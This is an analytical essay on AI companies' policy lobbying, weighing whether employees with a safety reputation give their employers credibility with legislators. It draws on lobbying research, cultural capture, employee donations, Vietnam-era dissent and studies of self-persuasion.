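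Defenders of the policy work can argue that a modest law that passes is better than a pause that no legislature will adopt. Suppose, with invented figures, that a pause would reduce the risk of catastrophe by 5 percentage points but has a 1% chance of becoming law, even with Anthropic's support, while the company's actual proposal would reduce the risk by 1 point and has a 20% chance. The expected reduction is 0.05 points for the pause and 0.2 points for the modest law, so lobbying for the modest law does four times as much good. The calculation changes if a frontier company's call for a pause would itself make a pause more likely, or would make the modest law look like a reasonable compromise. It also doesn't justify giving officials a milder account of the danger than staff give each other.

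Anthropic told Mills that keeping a model internal does not make it safe, that its responsibility starts in training, and that it "may slow down or hold back even when it costs us". It said it had delayed the first stage of training for a recent model to improve security. This is some evidence of sacrifice, although Anthropic alone decided how long to delay. Several employees at frontier companies told Mills that executives had lost touch with how severe the risks were. Hubinger, by contrast, thinks Anthropic, his employer, is trying its best.

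Anthropic's original responsible scaling policy committed it to pausing training if its safeguards fell behind its models' abilities. In February 2026 it dropped that commitment, arguing that one company's pause would achieve little while its competitors continued. SB 53 and SB 315 hold each company to the framework it has written for itself, so a company that weakens its framework also weakens its legal duties. Anthropic's federal proposal would make companies explain how they change their frameworks, but would not forbid them to weaken them. The proposal's independent evaluators would provide a partial remedy, since they would assess the danger itself as well as whether the company had obeyed its own rules.

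### Who would bear the cost

Some critics suspect that Anthropic's proposals serve its business. Experts and former government evaluators told the Associated Press that Anthropic and OpenAI appeared to be seeking public favour and trying to set the terms of their own oversight (*Anthropic and OpenAI sound the alarm on AI safety*, ABC News, 2026). Both companies were preparing to sell shares to the public at the time. Sarah Shoker, who used to lead OpenAI's geopolitics team, said that talk of human extinction distracts from present dangers such as the military use of AI.

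SB 53, SB 315 and the federal proposal all exempt companies below a high financial threshold, so the common charge that Anthropic wants to crush start-ups is weak. The argument is stronger for its large rivals, because a law that formalises what Anthropic already does would require less new work from Anthropic than from a company that has done less. Elon Musk's xAI, for example, would have had more work to do, since the founder of the watchdog AI Lab Watch called its safety framework "dreadful" in 2025. A power to restrict access to released models would be especially awkward for developers of downloadable ones. Anthropic also wants the government to act against distillation, in which a competitor trains its own model on the outputs of a better one. Such action would directly protect Anthropic's products.

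Anthropic answers that effective regulation means "more scrutiny of companies like ours, not less", and points out that it has been calling for regulation for several years. Its positions have also brought it political opposition. President Trump has called talk of AI endangering humanity a hoax, and *AI safety money floods into political races* (Curi, 2026) reports that his allies have opened "a new front" against Anthropic and the safety advocates around it. A company concerned only with its profits might have chosen a quieter way to burden its rivals. A rule can also benefit both the public and Anthropic, so the commercial benefit alone doesn't show that the rule is bad or that the staff promoting it are insincere.

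### Employee donations in 2026

Anthropic's employees gave money to politicians who favour the company's kind of regulation. By the end of March they had made 302 donations worth more than $880,000 directly to campaigns, according to Transformer's *AI safety's 'hard money' may be its secret weapon in the midterms*. The two largest recipients were Bores and Scott Wiener, the author of SB 1047 and SB 53, who was also running for Congress. In May Amodei gave $1 million to Public First, the political committee linked to Public First Action, and Mission Local found that five of his employees gave it a total of $2.2 million. Another employee, Daniel Ziegler, gave $790,000 to a separate group supporting Bores. *Anthropic Employees Donate Over $64,000 To Massachusetts State Campaigns* (Beale, 2026) reported that staff also gave to state campaigns in Massachusetts, where legislators were considering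 AI safety rules at the time.

The donation figures are too limited to support Mission Local's description of the company's workers and executives as "walking in lockstep". Transformer put the average at more than $12,500 per donor, which implies about 70 donors in a company of just over 3,000 people. The other 98% may agree with them, disagree or not care. There are also exceptions among the leaders. Co-founder Tom Brown gave $250,000 to a Republican super PAC. Shultz (2026), in *Anthropic Co-Founder Tom Brown Made More Donations to Conservative Causes*, observes that Brown's turn to Republican causes coincided with Anthropic's efforts to win over the Trump administration.

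Those who did donate may have agreed because staff persuaded the leaders, because the company hired people who already agreed, or because employees adopted their employer's views. Sixteen OpenAI employees gave $86,000 to Bores and seventeen gave $93,000 to Wiener, although OpenAI's president was funding the campaign against Bores. A Google DeepMind engineer gave $250,000 to Public First. These people reached the same political conclusions as Anthropic's donors without a chief executive setting the example, so conformity is a poor explanation for the pattern as a whole.

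Selection is a better explanation. Transformer notes that many of the largest donors at OpenAI appear to work on AI safety, and that the effective altruism movement and related online forums had encouraged gifts to the same candidates. Anthropic recruits heavily from the same community. If an employee would have given Bores $3,500 while working at a research nonprofit, the same gift after joining Anthropic reveals little about the company.

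There is less evidence that staff persuaded the leaders. Employees had given most of a million dollars to campaigns before Amodei donated in May, but he had supported AI regulation for years, and the company had made its own donation in February. A dispute with the Pentagon is a better example of influence, because staff pressure hindered something the company wanted. *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion* (Curi, 2026) reports that after Anthropic clashed with senior officials, researchers complicated its attempts to reach a deal.

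Conformity may still affect what employees say at work, even if it does not explain their donations. Coxon's colleagues endorsed his criticism under their own names, so Anthropic evidently tolerates much open dissent from researchers. All the Anthropic donors whom Mission Local named are also researchers or technical staff, and the people who present the company's position to Congress may not have the same freedom to disagree.

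## How staff with a safety reputation lend credibility to an employer

Policy employees known for caring about AI safety usually earned that reputation before they joined the company. They may have published research on dangerous capabilities, worked for a campaign group, or advised officials when few people in government had thought about the subject. After a frontier developer hires them, officials still take their calls because they trust them from that earlier work. But executives decide the company's position and lawyers check its statements, so these employees can no longer say everything they would have said before.

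An employee's safety reputation can mislead officials even if nobody lies. Officials expect an ordinary lobbyist to leave something out, so they look for what is missing, but they may assume the employee's account is complete.

Staff give their employer cover, in this sense, to the extent that their audience thinks they are more independent than they are. They give none if the audience knows what the employer has forbidden them to say, or if the employer has forbidden nothing. Sincere employees can still give a lot of cover, because they may believe everything they say while their employer forbids them to say other things. Staff may also censor themselves without being told to, which adds to the cover in ways they may not notice.

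### A worked example

In a hypothetical case, a legislator thinks an amendment is equally likely to be harmless or harmful, and someone she respects tells her it is harmless. How much this should change her view depends on how much more likely the speaker is to call an amendment harmless when it is harmless than when it is harmful.

| Speaker | Says "harmless" when it is | Says "harmless" when it is not | Ratio | Her probability afterwards |
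|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent expert | 90% | 30% | 3 | 75% |
| Constrained employee | 96% | 80% | 1.2 | About 55% |

She starts at odds of 1 to 1. The expert's word multiplies those odds by 3, which gives 3 to 1, or a probability of 75%. The employee's word multiplies them by only 1.2, which gives 1.2 to 1, or about 55%.

Her mistake is to treat the employee as the expert. She leaves the meeting 75% sure that the amendment is harmless, when she should be 55% sure. If she lets amendments through once she is 70% sure, she skips the close reading that this one needed. Over a hundred such assurances, she would expect about 25 harmful amendments and get about 45.

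The 80% in the table includes cases where the employee didn't lie, either because the company never showed them the lawyers' memo or because they truthfully answered a narrower question than the legislator had in mind. The legislator could also make the opposite mistake of applying the 1.2 to someone whose employer does let them speak freely, and so dismiss good advice. Nobody has measured either ratio for AI policy staff.

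### What a company gains from a trusted lobbyist

Scholars used to explain lobbying as either an exchange of campaign money for votes or a form of persuasion. Neither theory explains well why lobbyists spend so much of their time with legislators who already agree with them. In *Lobbying as Legislative Subsidy*, Hall and Deardorff (2006) proposed that lobbying is mainly a subsidy. A legislator cares about many subjects and has too few staff hours for all of them. A lobbyist who specialises in one subject offers policy analysis, draft text and political intelligence, such as which colleagues are wavering. The legislator then does more on that subject without changing her mind about it. Hall and Deardorff compared this to a matching grant, because her office must spend its own time to use the help. Serlin and You (2026) note that a large body of evidence on how lobbying works is still hard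 to reconcile with the idea that lobbyists buy favours.

The subsidy theory holds that lobbyists help their allies, so a company would not normally offer drafting help to a senator who wants to regulate it strictly, and she would not normally accept it. She might accept it from an employee who shares her fear of catastrophe. Hiring that employee gives the company access to the offices most likely to write strict laws. The senator may get a better bill, but she is also likely to be less guarded with someone she regards as an ally.

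Hall and Deardorff did not think deception was a serious problem. They argued that a group's testimony, reports and press releases usually make its aims plain, and that lying can ruin a lobbyist. But a senator may judge a safety-motivated employee's aims correctly and still mistake them for the company's. Hall and Deardorff allowed for something similar in their conclusion, noting that allies who share a goal may still differ over particular policies, and that deception could then become a problem again. This could happen when the senator and the company both want a bill, but the company also wants it to include an amendment that shields it from lawsuits.

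Clients evidently pay lobbyists for their connections as well as their knowledge. The economists Jordi Blanes i Vidal, Mirko Draca and Christian Fons-Rosen studied US lobbyists who had once worked for a member of Congress, and found that their revenue fell by 24% when that member left office. The lobbyists knew as much about policy as before, so the fall reflects the lost connection. This does not show that the lobbyists misled anyone, since people also share good information through connections. A safety reputation probably lasts longer than a tie to one politician, because it rests on the opinion of many researchers, aides and officials.

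### Why trust outlasts a change of employer

In *Cultural Capture and the Financial Crisis*, Kwak (2014) doubted that self-interest fully explained why American financial regulators so often sided with the banks before 2008. He argued that regulators are more likely to adopt a position when the person advancing it seems to belong to their own group, has high status or moves in their social circle. He called the result cultural capture.

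Kwak's evidence came mostly from psychology and economics experiments. People trusted members of their own group more even when the experimenters had formed the groups arbitrarily. Players whom experimenters had labelled "stars" after a trivia quiz received better offers in a bargaining game. He also cited a culture in which people listen more to great turtle hunters on public affairs, although hunting is an unrelated skill. Similarly, a legislator may give more weight to a celebrated AI researcher's opinion of a liability clause than to that of a lawyer who has drafted fifty such clauses.

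Personal contact can quickly create sympathy. Kwak quotes the blogger Steve Randy Waldman, who became more sympathetic to senior Treasury officials after a friendly meeting with them and concluded, "I have been corrupted, a little." Kwak attended a similar briefing and reports that the only material benefit was cookies.

For safety staff, shared identity is probably the most important of Kwak's three channels. Bank regulators and bank lobbyists had often held both jobs during their careers. An AI company's policy employee and a senator's aide may instead share a worry about AI safety that most of Washington has been slow to take seriously, which can make the employee seem like a colleague in a cause with few supporters.

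The theory is hard to test. Kwak accepted that in most cases nobody will be able to prove that cultural capture decided a policy, because people always have several reasons for what they believe. He conceded this again in *Cultural Capture in Black and White* (2016). The experiments show that these biases exist, but they mostly involved people playing for small stakes, not officials reading a bill.

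For *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* (2024), Wei, Ezell and colleagues held 17 interviews in early 2024 with policy experts in government, academia and civil society. None of the experts worked for a developer of general-purpose AI at the time. They named agenda-setting as a channel of industry influence in 15 interviews, direct advocacy in 13, and status in seven.

A former congressional staffer described to Wei and colleagues something close to lent credibility in the cryptocurrency industry. An exchange had sent Congress former senior officials who had worked on preventing cybercrime. They gave "a mix of genuinely helpful information" and points that suited the company. Better advice makes the two harder to separate, because each useful fact gives the listener another reason to accept the company's points.

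Other parts of the interviews fit the cover claim less well. The experts who worried about status were often describing executives who opposed regulation and told policymakers that real engineers are not afraid of AI, which is close to the opposite of a safety reputation. No interviewee thought regulators identified with the AI industry the way Kwak says they identified with finance, and most did not believe companies had captured US policy on general-purpose AI.

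When a comment to regulators cites few sources, its credibility may depend more on who signed it. In *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026) analysed 2,664 public comments on 40 federal proposals and requests for information related to AI. In comments of equal length, universities and civil society groups cited more than twice as many sources as businesses did, and the businesses' sources were mostly websites. Tran and colleagues suggest that some commenters rely more on assertion or on their own authority. But the study covers businesses of every kind, and it doesn't show which comments regulators believed.

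### An essay against treating company policy work as safety work

The essay *Corporate AI Labs' Odd Role in Their Own Governance* appeared on the Effective Altruism Forum in July 2024 and on Dominik Hermle's Substack. It argues in detail that safety-motivated policy staff provide cover for their employers, and concludes that officials and safety advocates should treat an AI company's policy work as corporate lobbying, whatever the motives of the people who do it.

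Hermle first argues that staying at the frontier takes enormous sums, which come from large technology companies and investors who expect a return. A developer that put safety ahead of profit would lose its backing to one that did not, so even the most safety-minded company has to maximise profit. He points to the weekend in 2023 when OpenAI's board removed Altman and Microsoft came close to taking most of the company's staff and computing power. Anthropic's decision in 2026 to drop its promise to pause training also fits the argument. But Anthropic has also delayed a training run to improve security, given $40 million to a group that campaigns for regulation, and split with OpenAI over SB 1047. These actions fit the argument less well, and investors seem to leave executives more freedom than Hermle allows.

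Hermle next claims that profit-maximisers resist outside constraints even when they endorse them in principle, and that when they cannot stop a rule, they try to make it cheap for themselves or hard on their competitors. OpenAI's opposition to SB 1047 and its early support for the Illinois liability shield fit this claim well. In 2026, however, OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed compulsory audits, and Anthropic suggested letting a government agency block releases. Hermle could reply that such rules suit companies that already test their models. But if supporting a rule and opposing it both count as profit-seeking, no conduct could count against his claim. A better test would be whether a company supports a rule that would cost it more than its rivals. The laws that OpenAI and Anthropic have endorsed apply to all large developers, so they do not settle the matter.

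Hermle infers from this that a company will not keep paying a large department to write proposals that hurt its business. Executives can veto a paper or cut a team's budget. Employees can also hold back without being asked, to protect their salary, shares and future influence. He says this can happen without anyone on these teams being selfish or ill-intentioned. Miles Brundage's complaint about the limits on publishing at OpenAI supports the inference. Jack Clark's statement that his team gave officials advice unfavourable to Anthropic counts against it, though Clark was describing his own work. Every employer limits what its representatives say, and how tightly AI companies do so is an open question.

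Hermle writes that policy staff with high standing among nonprofits and government bodies make suggestions that serve business interests, and that these suggestions face much less scrutiny than lobbying would in other industries. The claim that such staff provide cover depends most on this last step, for which he has the least evidence. His main evidence is that people in AI safety often regard joining a corporate lobbying team as a good career step, whereas in most industries a campaigner who does so is at best helping with greenwashing and at worst betraying the cause. This shows that safety advocates trust these employees, but not that legislators check their proposals less. SB 1047's author, for example, rejected several of Anthropic's requested amendments. Less scrutiny is easier to imagine for bills that attract no press, but Hermle gives no example.

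Hermle also argues that the jobs waste talent, because the same people could do more in government, research or advocacy, where no AI company limits what they propose. Public bodies need them, and von Knebel notes in a policy brief for the Canadian AI institute Mila that higher private pay makes it hard for regulators to recruit specialists. But Hermle does not discuss who would replace them at the company, and an equally persuasive lobbyist with no interest in safety would offset some of the gain.

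Hermle exempts technical safety work from this argument. Companies want their models to be reliable and follow instructions, so safety work often improves the product too. He adds that technical staff are probably enough to provide the other benefits of safety-minded insiders, such as whistleblowing and a better company culture. Events at OpenAI in 2026 partly support this view, since the employees known to have challenged the company's politics were researchers and engineers.

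Employing a well-known safety researcher can make a company look trustworthy, even if the researcher never meets an official. Some researchers also expect to defend their employer to officials. One at OpenAI, for example, was glad to have the company's statement on political advocacy to show congressional staff.

### Three replies

Defenders of these jobs can answer that officials need the companies' knowledge. Google DeepMind's generative AI research has more citations than that of the top four academic institutions combined, according to *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (2025). Legislators who want to understand a frontier model will eventually have to ask someone who has built one. The difficulty, as *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) describes it, is that policymakers know they lack expertise and seek it from dominant technology companies, which have their own interests at stake.

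The reply works better for facts than for judgements. If an employee says it takes three days to work out how an intruder got into a model's servers, an official can check that with another company or a security consultant. The claim that an amendment is harmless combines a reading of the text, a forecast of how courts will apply it and an opinion about what counts as harm, so an official who accepts it is mostly trusting the speaker. A legislator's office can accept the employee's three-day estimate and still have its own lawyer read the amendment.

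Officials may also already discount what companies tell them. In Gallup surveys from 2007 to 2017, between 56% and 64% of respondents rated the honesty and ethics of lobbyists as low or very low. Research on federal agencies suggests that regulators can hear a company out without doing what it asks. Tran and colleagues cite an analysis of 854 federal rules, which found that agencies left the binding text unchanged in about two-thirds of the cases where they cited a public comment. Agencies often cited comments they then rejected, particularly those from well-resourced groups.

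However, people distrust lobbyists as a class, and they may not think of someone with the title "policy researcher" as a lobbyist. Partial discounting would also solve only part of the problem. If the legislator in the worked example lowered the employee's ratio from 3 to 2, she would still be 67% sure that the amendment was harmless, 12 points more than she should be.

Staff can also refuse to vouch for a proposal they doubt. In the example, the employee declines to call the amendment harmless in 4% of cases when it is harmless and in 20% of cases when it is not. A refusal should therefore lower the legislator's probability that the amendment is harmless from 50% to about 17%, a much larger change than the employee's assurance could justify. Being able to refuse also gives the employee some power inside the company, because colleagues who want a trusted person to present an amendment may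 have to fix it first.

But the legislator has to notice the refusal. If the company sends somebody else to the meeting, she can't tell whether the employee refused or was on holiday. The employee can inform her more reliably by telling her which subjects the employer won't let them discuss and whether they have read the company's legal analysis. She can then judge how much to trust the assurance. An employer that allows this gives up some of the credibility it gained by hiring the employee.

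### OpenAI in Washington and Brussels

OpenAI's conduct in 2022 and 2023 is a useful test because one of its private requests became public. On 16 May 2023 Sam Altman told a Senate subcommittee that he would create "a new agency that licenses any effort above a certain scale of capabilities". The agency he described could also take a licence away, according to Fox News' *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman invites federal regulation on artificial intelligence*. He wanted oversight to focus on the few companies able to train the largest models, including OpenAI. GeekWire (2023) called this a marked contrast with past technology leaders. Several senators from both parties supported the idea of a new agency at the hearing, according to the law firm Pillsbury.

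Five weeks later Perrigo (2023), in *OpenAI Lobbied E.U. to Water Down AI Regulation*, reported on documents that TIME obtained from the European Commission through freedom of information requests. They showed that OpenAI had asked for changes to the EU's AI Act that would have reduced the company's regulatory burden. In a seven-page white paper sent to EU officials in September 2022, OpenAI said, "By itself, GPT-3 is not a high-risk system." (GPT-3 was an earlier OpenAI language model.) According to eDiscovery Today's *OpenAI Lobbied* (2023), OpenAI's position was in line with that of Microsoft and Google. Microsoft and Google wanted the strictest duties to fall on businesses that set out to use AI for something risky, not on the often larger companies that build general-purpose models.

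The draft EU legislators had approved by June 2023 did not treat general-purpose AI as inherently high-risk. It put lighter duties on the makers of powerful "foundation models", a category OpenAI had encouraged, according to Digital Watch's *OpenAI’s lobbying efforts*. Sarah Chander of the advocacy group European Digital Rights told TIME that OpenAI "got what they asked for", the International Business Times reported.

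The two positions do not flatly contradict each other. GPT-3 was much weaker than the systems that worried Altman in 2023, and a person could honestly want licences for the most powerful models and light rules for GPT-3. ChatGPT also came out in the eight months between the white paper and the hearing. The principles behind the two positions are harder to reconcile. Altman proposed in Washington that developers be regulated according to what their models can do, whereas OpenAI had favoured regulation in Brussels based on how customers use the models, which would have left developers of general-purpose models with fewer duties.

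The requests also differed in how much they could affect the company. No licensing bill was close to passing in May 2023, so Altman's proposal committed OpenAI to nothing, while the white paper addressed a law that EU institutions were already writing. A general call for regulation is weak evidence of what a company wants if companies that lobby for lighter rules make the same call. The documents showed that OpenAI had called for regulation and lobbied for lighter rules within a year. Officials who remembered its EU lobbying had less reason to be surprised when it opposed SB 1047 in 2024.

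The case has weaknesses as evidence for the cover claim, though. Altman was a chief executive, and no senator could have mistaken him for an independent expert. Any extra trust he gained came from seeming to argue against his own interest, not from a reputation earned elsewhere. His testimony also came after the white paper, so it cannot have led EU officials to read the paper less carefully when it arrived. Microsoft and Google had been making the same argument, so the lighter rules are not clear evidence of OpenAI's influence either. The case does show that a company's public support for regulation can be a poor guide to what it asks for in private.

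It would take more cases to know how common that is. Wei and colleagues write that many companies that support regulation in public are much less supportive in private, but they cite press reports, including one by Perrigo from 2023, so their statement adds little independent evidence. One reader of Hermle's essay commented in 2024 that people in Washington and the EU had privately described Anthropic and other companies in similar terms. These sources declined to go on the record, so their accounts remain rumours. Anthropic's public positions have since become stricter.

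TIME could compare what OpenAI asked for in public and in private because the European Commission has to answer requests for documents. The US Freedom of Information Act does not apply to Congress, so a similar paper sent to a senator's office would normally stay private.

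## How the job changes what staff say and believe

Officials trust a safety-motivated employee partly because of what that person said before joining the company. If company staff later sound milder than other people who worry about AI, the company may have hired people with mild views, managers may be promoting those who object least, staff may be keeping their objections to themselves, or they may have changed their minds. A legislator's aide who asks directly might still hear objections from an employee who has been keeping quiet, but not from one who has changed their mind.

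One of the best descriptions of these processes concerns the Vietnam War. In *How Could Vietnam Happen?*, Thomson (1968) asked how able and well-meaning US officials had produced such a disastrous policy, and what had become of the doubters among them. He had been one of the doubters, as an East Asia specialist at the State Department and the White House from 1961 to 1966. His account shows how an institution can absorb dissent, but it is one participant's memory of a government at war and does not show how often AI companies do the same.

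### Who applies and who is hired

People who think nobody should build frontier AI rarely apply to the companies building it, and interviewers tend to prefer candidates who accept what the company is doing. New staff therefore agree with their employer more than other people who worry about AI do, without any of them having changed their mind.

The State Department's Far East bureau had gone through a harsher version of this. It had lost its best China experts to McCarthyism, the anti-communist campaign of the early 1950s. According to Thomson, those who remained generally supported the close containment and isolation of mainland China. Even after a new head began to change the staff, there was almost no effort to bring the exiled experts back.

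Sensible career advice can have a similar effect. Neel Nanda, who leads an AI safety team at Google DeepMind, told the podcast host Robert Wiblin in 2025 that jobs at less safety-focused companies suit people who can work with colleagues they disagree with on important questions without "gritting your teeth every day". Following this advice should reduce burnout, but it would also keep away the people most troubled by such disagreement.

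If selection explains the agreement, recruits will already differ on their first day from people who turned down the same job, and their views will change little afterwards. Reasonable hiring would produce the same pattern, because someone who wants the company to close can hardly negotiate its position on audits in good faith, and candidates may choose an employer because it really is more careful. Carlsmith (2025), in *Leaving Open Philanthropy going to Anthropic*, wrote that he felt more comfortable joining Anthropic than some of its competitors because of its attitude to safety. He had spent almost seven years at Open Philanthropy, a large funder, mostly studying AI risk. He also worried that gathering so many safety-minded people in one company could lead to group-think and make them less willing to criticise it.

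Even if it is reasonable for a company to hire people who share its views, outsiders should give agreement among fifty of its employees less weight than agreement among fifty people chosen without regard to their opinions.

### Saving objections for a bigger fight

Thomson blamed officials' silence mainly on what he called the "effectiveness trap". An official was effective if his training, style and connections made colleagues listen to him, and the most ominous rumour about him was that he was losing that effectiveness. To protect it, officials gave way on one issue so that they could be effective on later ones. Thomson saw this even in senior men whose wealth and place in history were secure, so needing the salary cannot fully explain it. Resigning looked even worse, because it meant giving up even a marginal chance to prevent a few bad things.

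Silence can be the right choice. Suppose, with invented figures, that a policy employee has a 10% chance of stopping a harmful amendment if she objects to it, but objecting would annoy executives and cut her chance of winning a later, more important fight from 20% to 15%. If stopping the amendment is worth 1 and winning the later fight is worth 5, objecting gains 0.1 and loses 0.25 on average, so she should keep quiet.

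But this assumes that the later fight will come and that she will speak up when it does. If she thinks that is only 30% likely, the expected loss from objecting now falls to 0.075, and she should object. With these figures, staying silent is better only if she is more than 40% sure. She could also repeat the calculation before every dispute, always expect a more important one later, and never object. This is especially easy at a company whose staff expect each new model to be more dangerous than the last.

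Someone who is really saving their influence, and not just finding reasons to keep waiting, should be able to tell a trusted friend in advance what would make them object openly, and should then object when it happens.

Public silence is a poor guide to what an employee believes, however, because the employee may be objecting forcefully in private or may not think the objection is worth making. *Safety researchers should take a public stance*, by Ishual and Bagiński, argues that staff who joined AI companies to make them safer, but would prefer a ban on artificial general intelligence, should say so publicly. One person who replied to the essay thought a ban might be nice in theory but was not "remotely politically tractable", and would rather argue for policies more likely to happen. That is a respectable reason for not campaigning for a ban, but the prediction is partly self-fulfilling,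 since what insiders say in public affects what legislators think is possible.

Silence can also leave the person in charge worse informed. In the summer of 1964 President Johnson asked his advisers for the widest possible range of options on Vietnam. They agreed on bombing the North and presented it alongside two alternatives that Thomson called phony, which were in effect to blow up the world or run away. If a company's policy staff all hold back, the chief executive may likewise think that nobody in the company sees a case for supporting a bill.

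### Dissenters who stay

Some officials did speak up, and their colleagues made them feel at home, which Thomson called the "domestication of dissenters". When George Ball, the Undersecretary of State, began to express doubts about the war, the others encouraged him to become the in-house devil's advocate and periodically asked for his opinion as the war escalated. This allowed Ball to feel that he had fought for what was right and the others to feel that they had given his side a full hearing. Johnson is said to have greeted another doubter, Bill Moyers, as "Mr. Stop-the-Bombing". Thomson admitted that he himself had enjoyed being his employer's "favorite dove". He also accepted that matters might have got worse faster if Ball had kept silent or left earlier.

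The economist Albert Hirschman took up this account in *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), his book about leaving organisations and objecting from within them. He argued that an official dissenter's position becomes predictable, which makes it easy for colleagues to discount. By agreeing to act as a member of the team, the dissenter also gives up in advance their strongest weapon, the threat to resign in protest. OpenAI's researchers had not given up this threat in the dispute over the super PAC, when they warned of departures.

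An institution benefits from tolerating a dissenter because doing so eases the consciences of those who disagree with the dissenter, keeps an able person at work, and keeps that person's criticism out of the newspapers. The Johnson administration also used its doubters to deal with critics. Thomson's senior colleague on East Asia at the White House, who had worked on Indochina since 1954, spent three-quarters of his working days on public relations. He drafted replies to important critics, wrote conciliatory passages for presidential speeches, and met delegations of angry Quakers, clergymen and academics. According to Thomson, doubters got this work because their own doubts seemed to make them best at soothing other people's. They had orders to keep the critics away from busy policy-makers.

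This closely resembles the cover claim about AI companies, although the visitors were critics of the war and may have left as angry as they came. The officials who received them sincerely shared their worries but could not change the policy. Thomson's most discouraging task was preparing a White House pamphlet called *Why Vietnam*. He fought unsuccessfully to add a question mark to the title.

An AI company that keeps outspoken critics on its staff may be doing the same thing, or may simply be well run. Good organisations ask somebody to argue the other side, and that person will often lose because the majority is right. To tell the difference, an outsider would need to know whether executives hear the dissenter before or after they decide, and whether the dissenter has ever changed a decision. Anthropic tolerates public warnings from researchers such as Evan Hubinger, but that does not show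 whether their disagreement affects what its lobbyists ask for.

### Who gets promoted

Promotion can make a policy team more agreeable even if everybody on it speaks freely. The average State Department desk officer inherited a policy towards a country and saw his job as passing it on intact. Thomson wrote that doing this generally earned promotion. As Vietnam became more important, "can-do guys", whom he described as loyal and energetic fixers, replaced the increasingly pessimistic experts.

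A slight preference for agreeable staff adds up over several promotions. Suppose that half of a team's junior staff are agreeable and half are blunt, and that the agreeable ones are one and a half times as likely to move up at each of three promotions. About 77% of the staff at the top will then be agreeable. Senior staff will agree with each other more than junior staff do, even though nobody has been silenced or persuaded. Someone who keeps reopening settled questions would probably not do well in Anthropic's strategic advisory post, whose holder has to resolve internal disputes.

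Managers also have good reasons to promote people who finish things. Being right about a risk does not qualify someone to run a team, and some persistent objectors are bad colleagues. The ideal test would compare people whose work was equally good to see whether those who had opposed executives rose more slowly, but companies keep those records private. Outsiders can still look for policy employees who fought the leadership over a bill, lost, and were later promoted. A few such cases would count against the suspicion that opposing executives slows promotion.

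### Changing one's mind

Staff may also come to believe what their colleagues believe. They hear the same arguments every day, read the same internal documents, and seldom talk at work with anyone who thinks the company should not exist. Carlsmith described people as "quite epistemically permeable" and worried that an AI company could be an echo chamber. An Anthropic employee who replied to his essay thought their shares in the company biased them far less than having a high-status job, being reluctant to hurt people's feelings and enjoying being in the know. Nanda told Wiblin that he can keep a very different view from the people around him, but that it takes "active effort".

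An institution's vocabulary can contribute to this. Thomson remembered officials in quiet, thickly carpeted rooms discussing bombing as "systematic pressure". When they were deciding how heavy it should be, an assistant secretary answered that "our orchestration should be mainly violins, but with periodic touches of brass". Each decision also gave participants a stake in having been right. To change their minds later, they would have had to disown a series of earlier decisions.

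Part of a policy employee's job is to argue for the company's position, and experimental evidence suggests that arguing for a position changes what people believe. *Self-Persuasion* (Schwardmann, Tripodi and van der Weele, 2021) studied 473 people from 58 countries at four international debating competitions. The organisers randomly assigned each debater to one side of a topical motion, such as one regretting the EU's freedom of movement, and gave them 15 minutes to prepare. Debaters could win money by accurately estimating how likely it was that a factual claim useful to one side was true, and how likely that side was to win the same debate in other rooms. They also divided a sum of money between a neutral charity and one connected with the motion.

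Debaters leaned towards their assigned side before anyone had given a speech. On the two questions about likelihood, the two sides differed by about a quarter of a standard deviation. If opinions follow a bell curve, the average debater on one side was more favourable to it than about 60% of those on the other, compared with 50% if there were no effect. The charity choices showed only a weak effect. Hearing the opposing arguments for an hour did not clearly reduce the gap, and raising the prize for accuracy from €5 to €50 made no statistically significant difference. More experienced and successful debaters were less biased about facts, but not about the strength of their side.

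The effect was about a fifth as large as the average in laboratory studies. Schwardmann and colleagues measured it just before and just after each debate, so their study doesn't show how long it lasts. A lobbyist who argues for one company for three years might drift much further than a student with 15 minutes to prepare. But lobbyists choose their employer, so many already agree with much of what they argue. Debaters whose beliefs happened to fit their side scored higher. If the same holds for lobbying, companies have a reason to prefer staff who believe the case they present.

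### The case for the insider's changed mind

Insiders also learn things that outsiders do not. An advocate who joins a company wanting incidents reported within 24 hours may discover that engineers need three days to work out what happened, and that a rushed report would mislead the regulator. Supporting a 72-hour deadline would then reflect new knowledge. Staff also see which executives keep their promises, how the newest models behave and whether a rival's safety claims are credible. Much of the case for having safety-motivated people inside a company depends on this knowledge, so it makes little sense to distrust them whenever they use it.

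Nanda told Wiblin he used to assume that a large company was already doing anything profitable and would not allow anything unprofitable, which left a safety team with little to do. After working in real companies, he came to think this was "incredibly wrong". He now thinks many useful changes happen only if a safety team pushes them through, because looking for them is nobody else's job, though few people would object. This is a specific claim about how companies work, which employees elsewhere can check against their own experience. It also makes his own job look more worthwhile, so we can't tell from the direction of the change alone whether he learned something or adapted his beliefs to the job.

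Inside knowledge does not always make people more comfortable with their employer. Staff at Anthropic and OpenAI, for example, have been alarmed about unreleased models. But that evidence comes mostly from people close to the technology, and policy staff may see fewer of the alarming results and spend more of their time defending the company.

Carlsmith considered promising not to let his views move closer to those of his new colleagues. He decided against it because he did not think he had strong enough reason to mistrust his own future conclusions.

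### Telling learning from adaptation

People should not be able to predict which way new facts will move their views. Someone who puts the risk of catastrophe at 20% might think they are equally likely to end up at 10% or 30%. If they already expect to be at 10% after two years in the job, they should either move to 10% now or suspect that something other than evidence will change their mind. Among many recruits, learning should therefore move some towards the employer's view and others away from it.

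Recruits' views could still all shift in the same direction if outsiders share a mistake that inside knowledge corrects. In that case, the views of recruits at rival companies should shift in that direction too. If people who join OpenAI become more favourable to OpenAI's positions while people who join Anthropic become more favourable to Anthropic's, their colleagues are a likelier cause than facts about frontier models.

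These comparisons require a record of what people thought before they joined. Carlsmith wrote an unusually full one when he went to Anthropic in November 2025 to help design the character of its model, Claude. He put the chance that technology like Anthropic's would destroy humanity's future in double digits, and thought no private company should be in a position to impose such a risk. He believed he was substantially more worried about AI systems pursuing the wrong goals than the typical person at Anthropic was. He also thought it plausible that he would push harder for regulation than the company did, though he did not know the details of its policy work.

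If he answered the same questions again after a few years and explained any changes, readers could judge his reasons. But he showed the essay to Anthropic's communications staff before publishing it, and people who have stated a view publicly may stick to it out of pride. He also wasn't joining the policy team. A policy employee's record would be more useful if it covered particular questions, such as liability and outside audits, and said what evidence would change the answers.

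Working at a company can teach someone a lot about what an audit costs, but much less about whether a private firm is entitled to risk other people's lives. A change of view on the second question therefore needs more explanation than a change on the first. When the facts that changed someone's mind are confidential, the company could show them to an outside expert and see whether the expert reaches the same conclusion.

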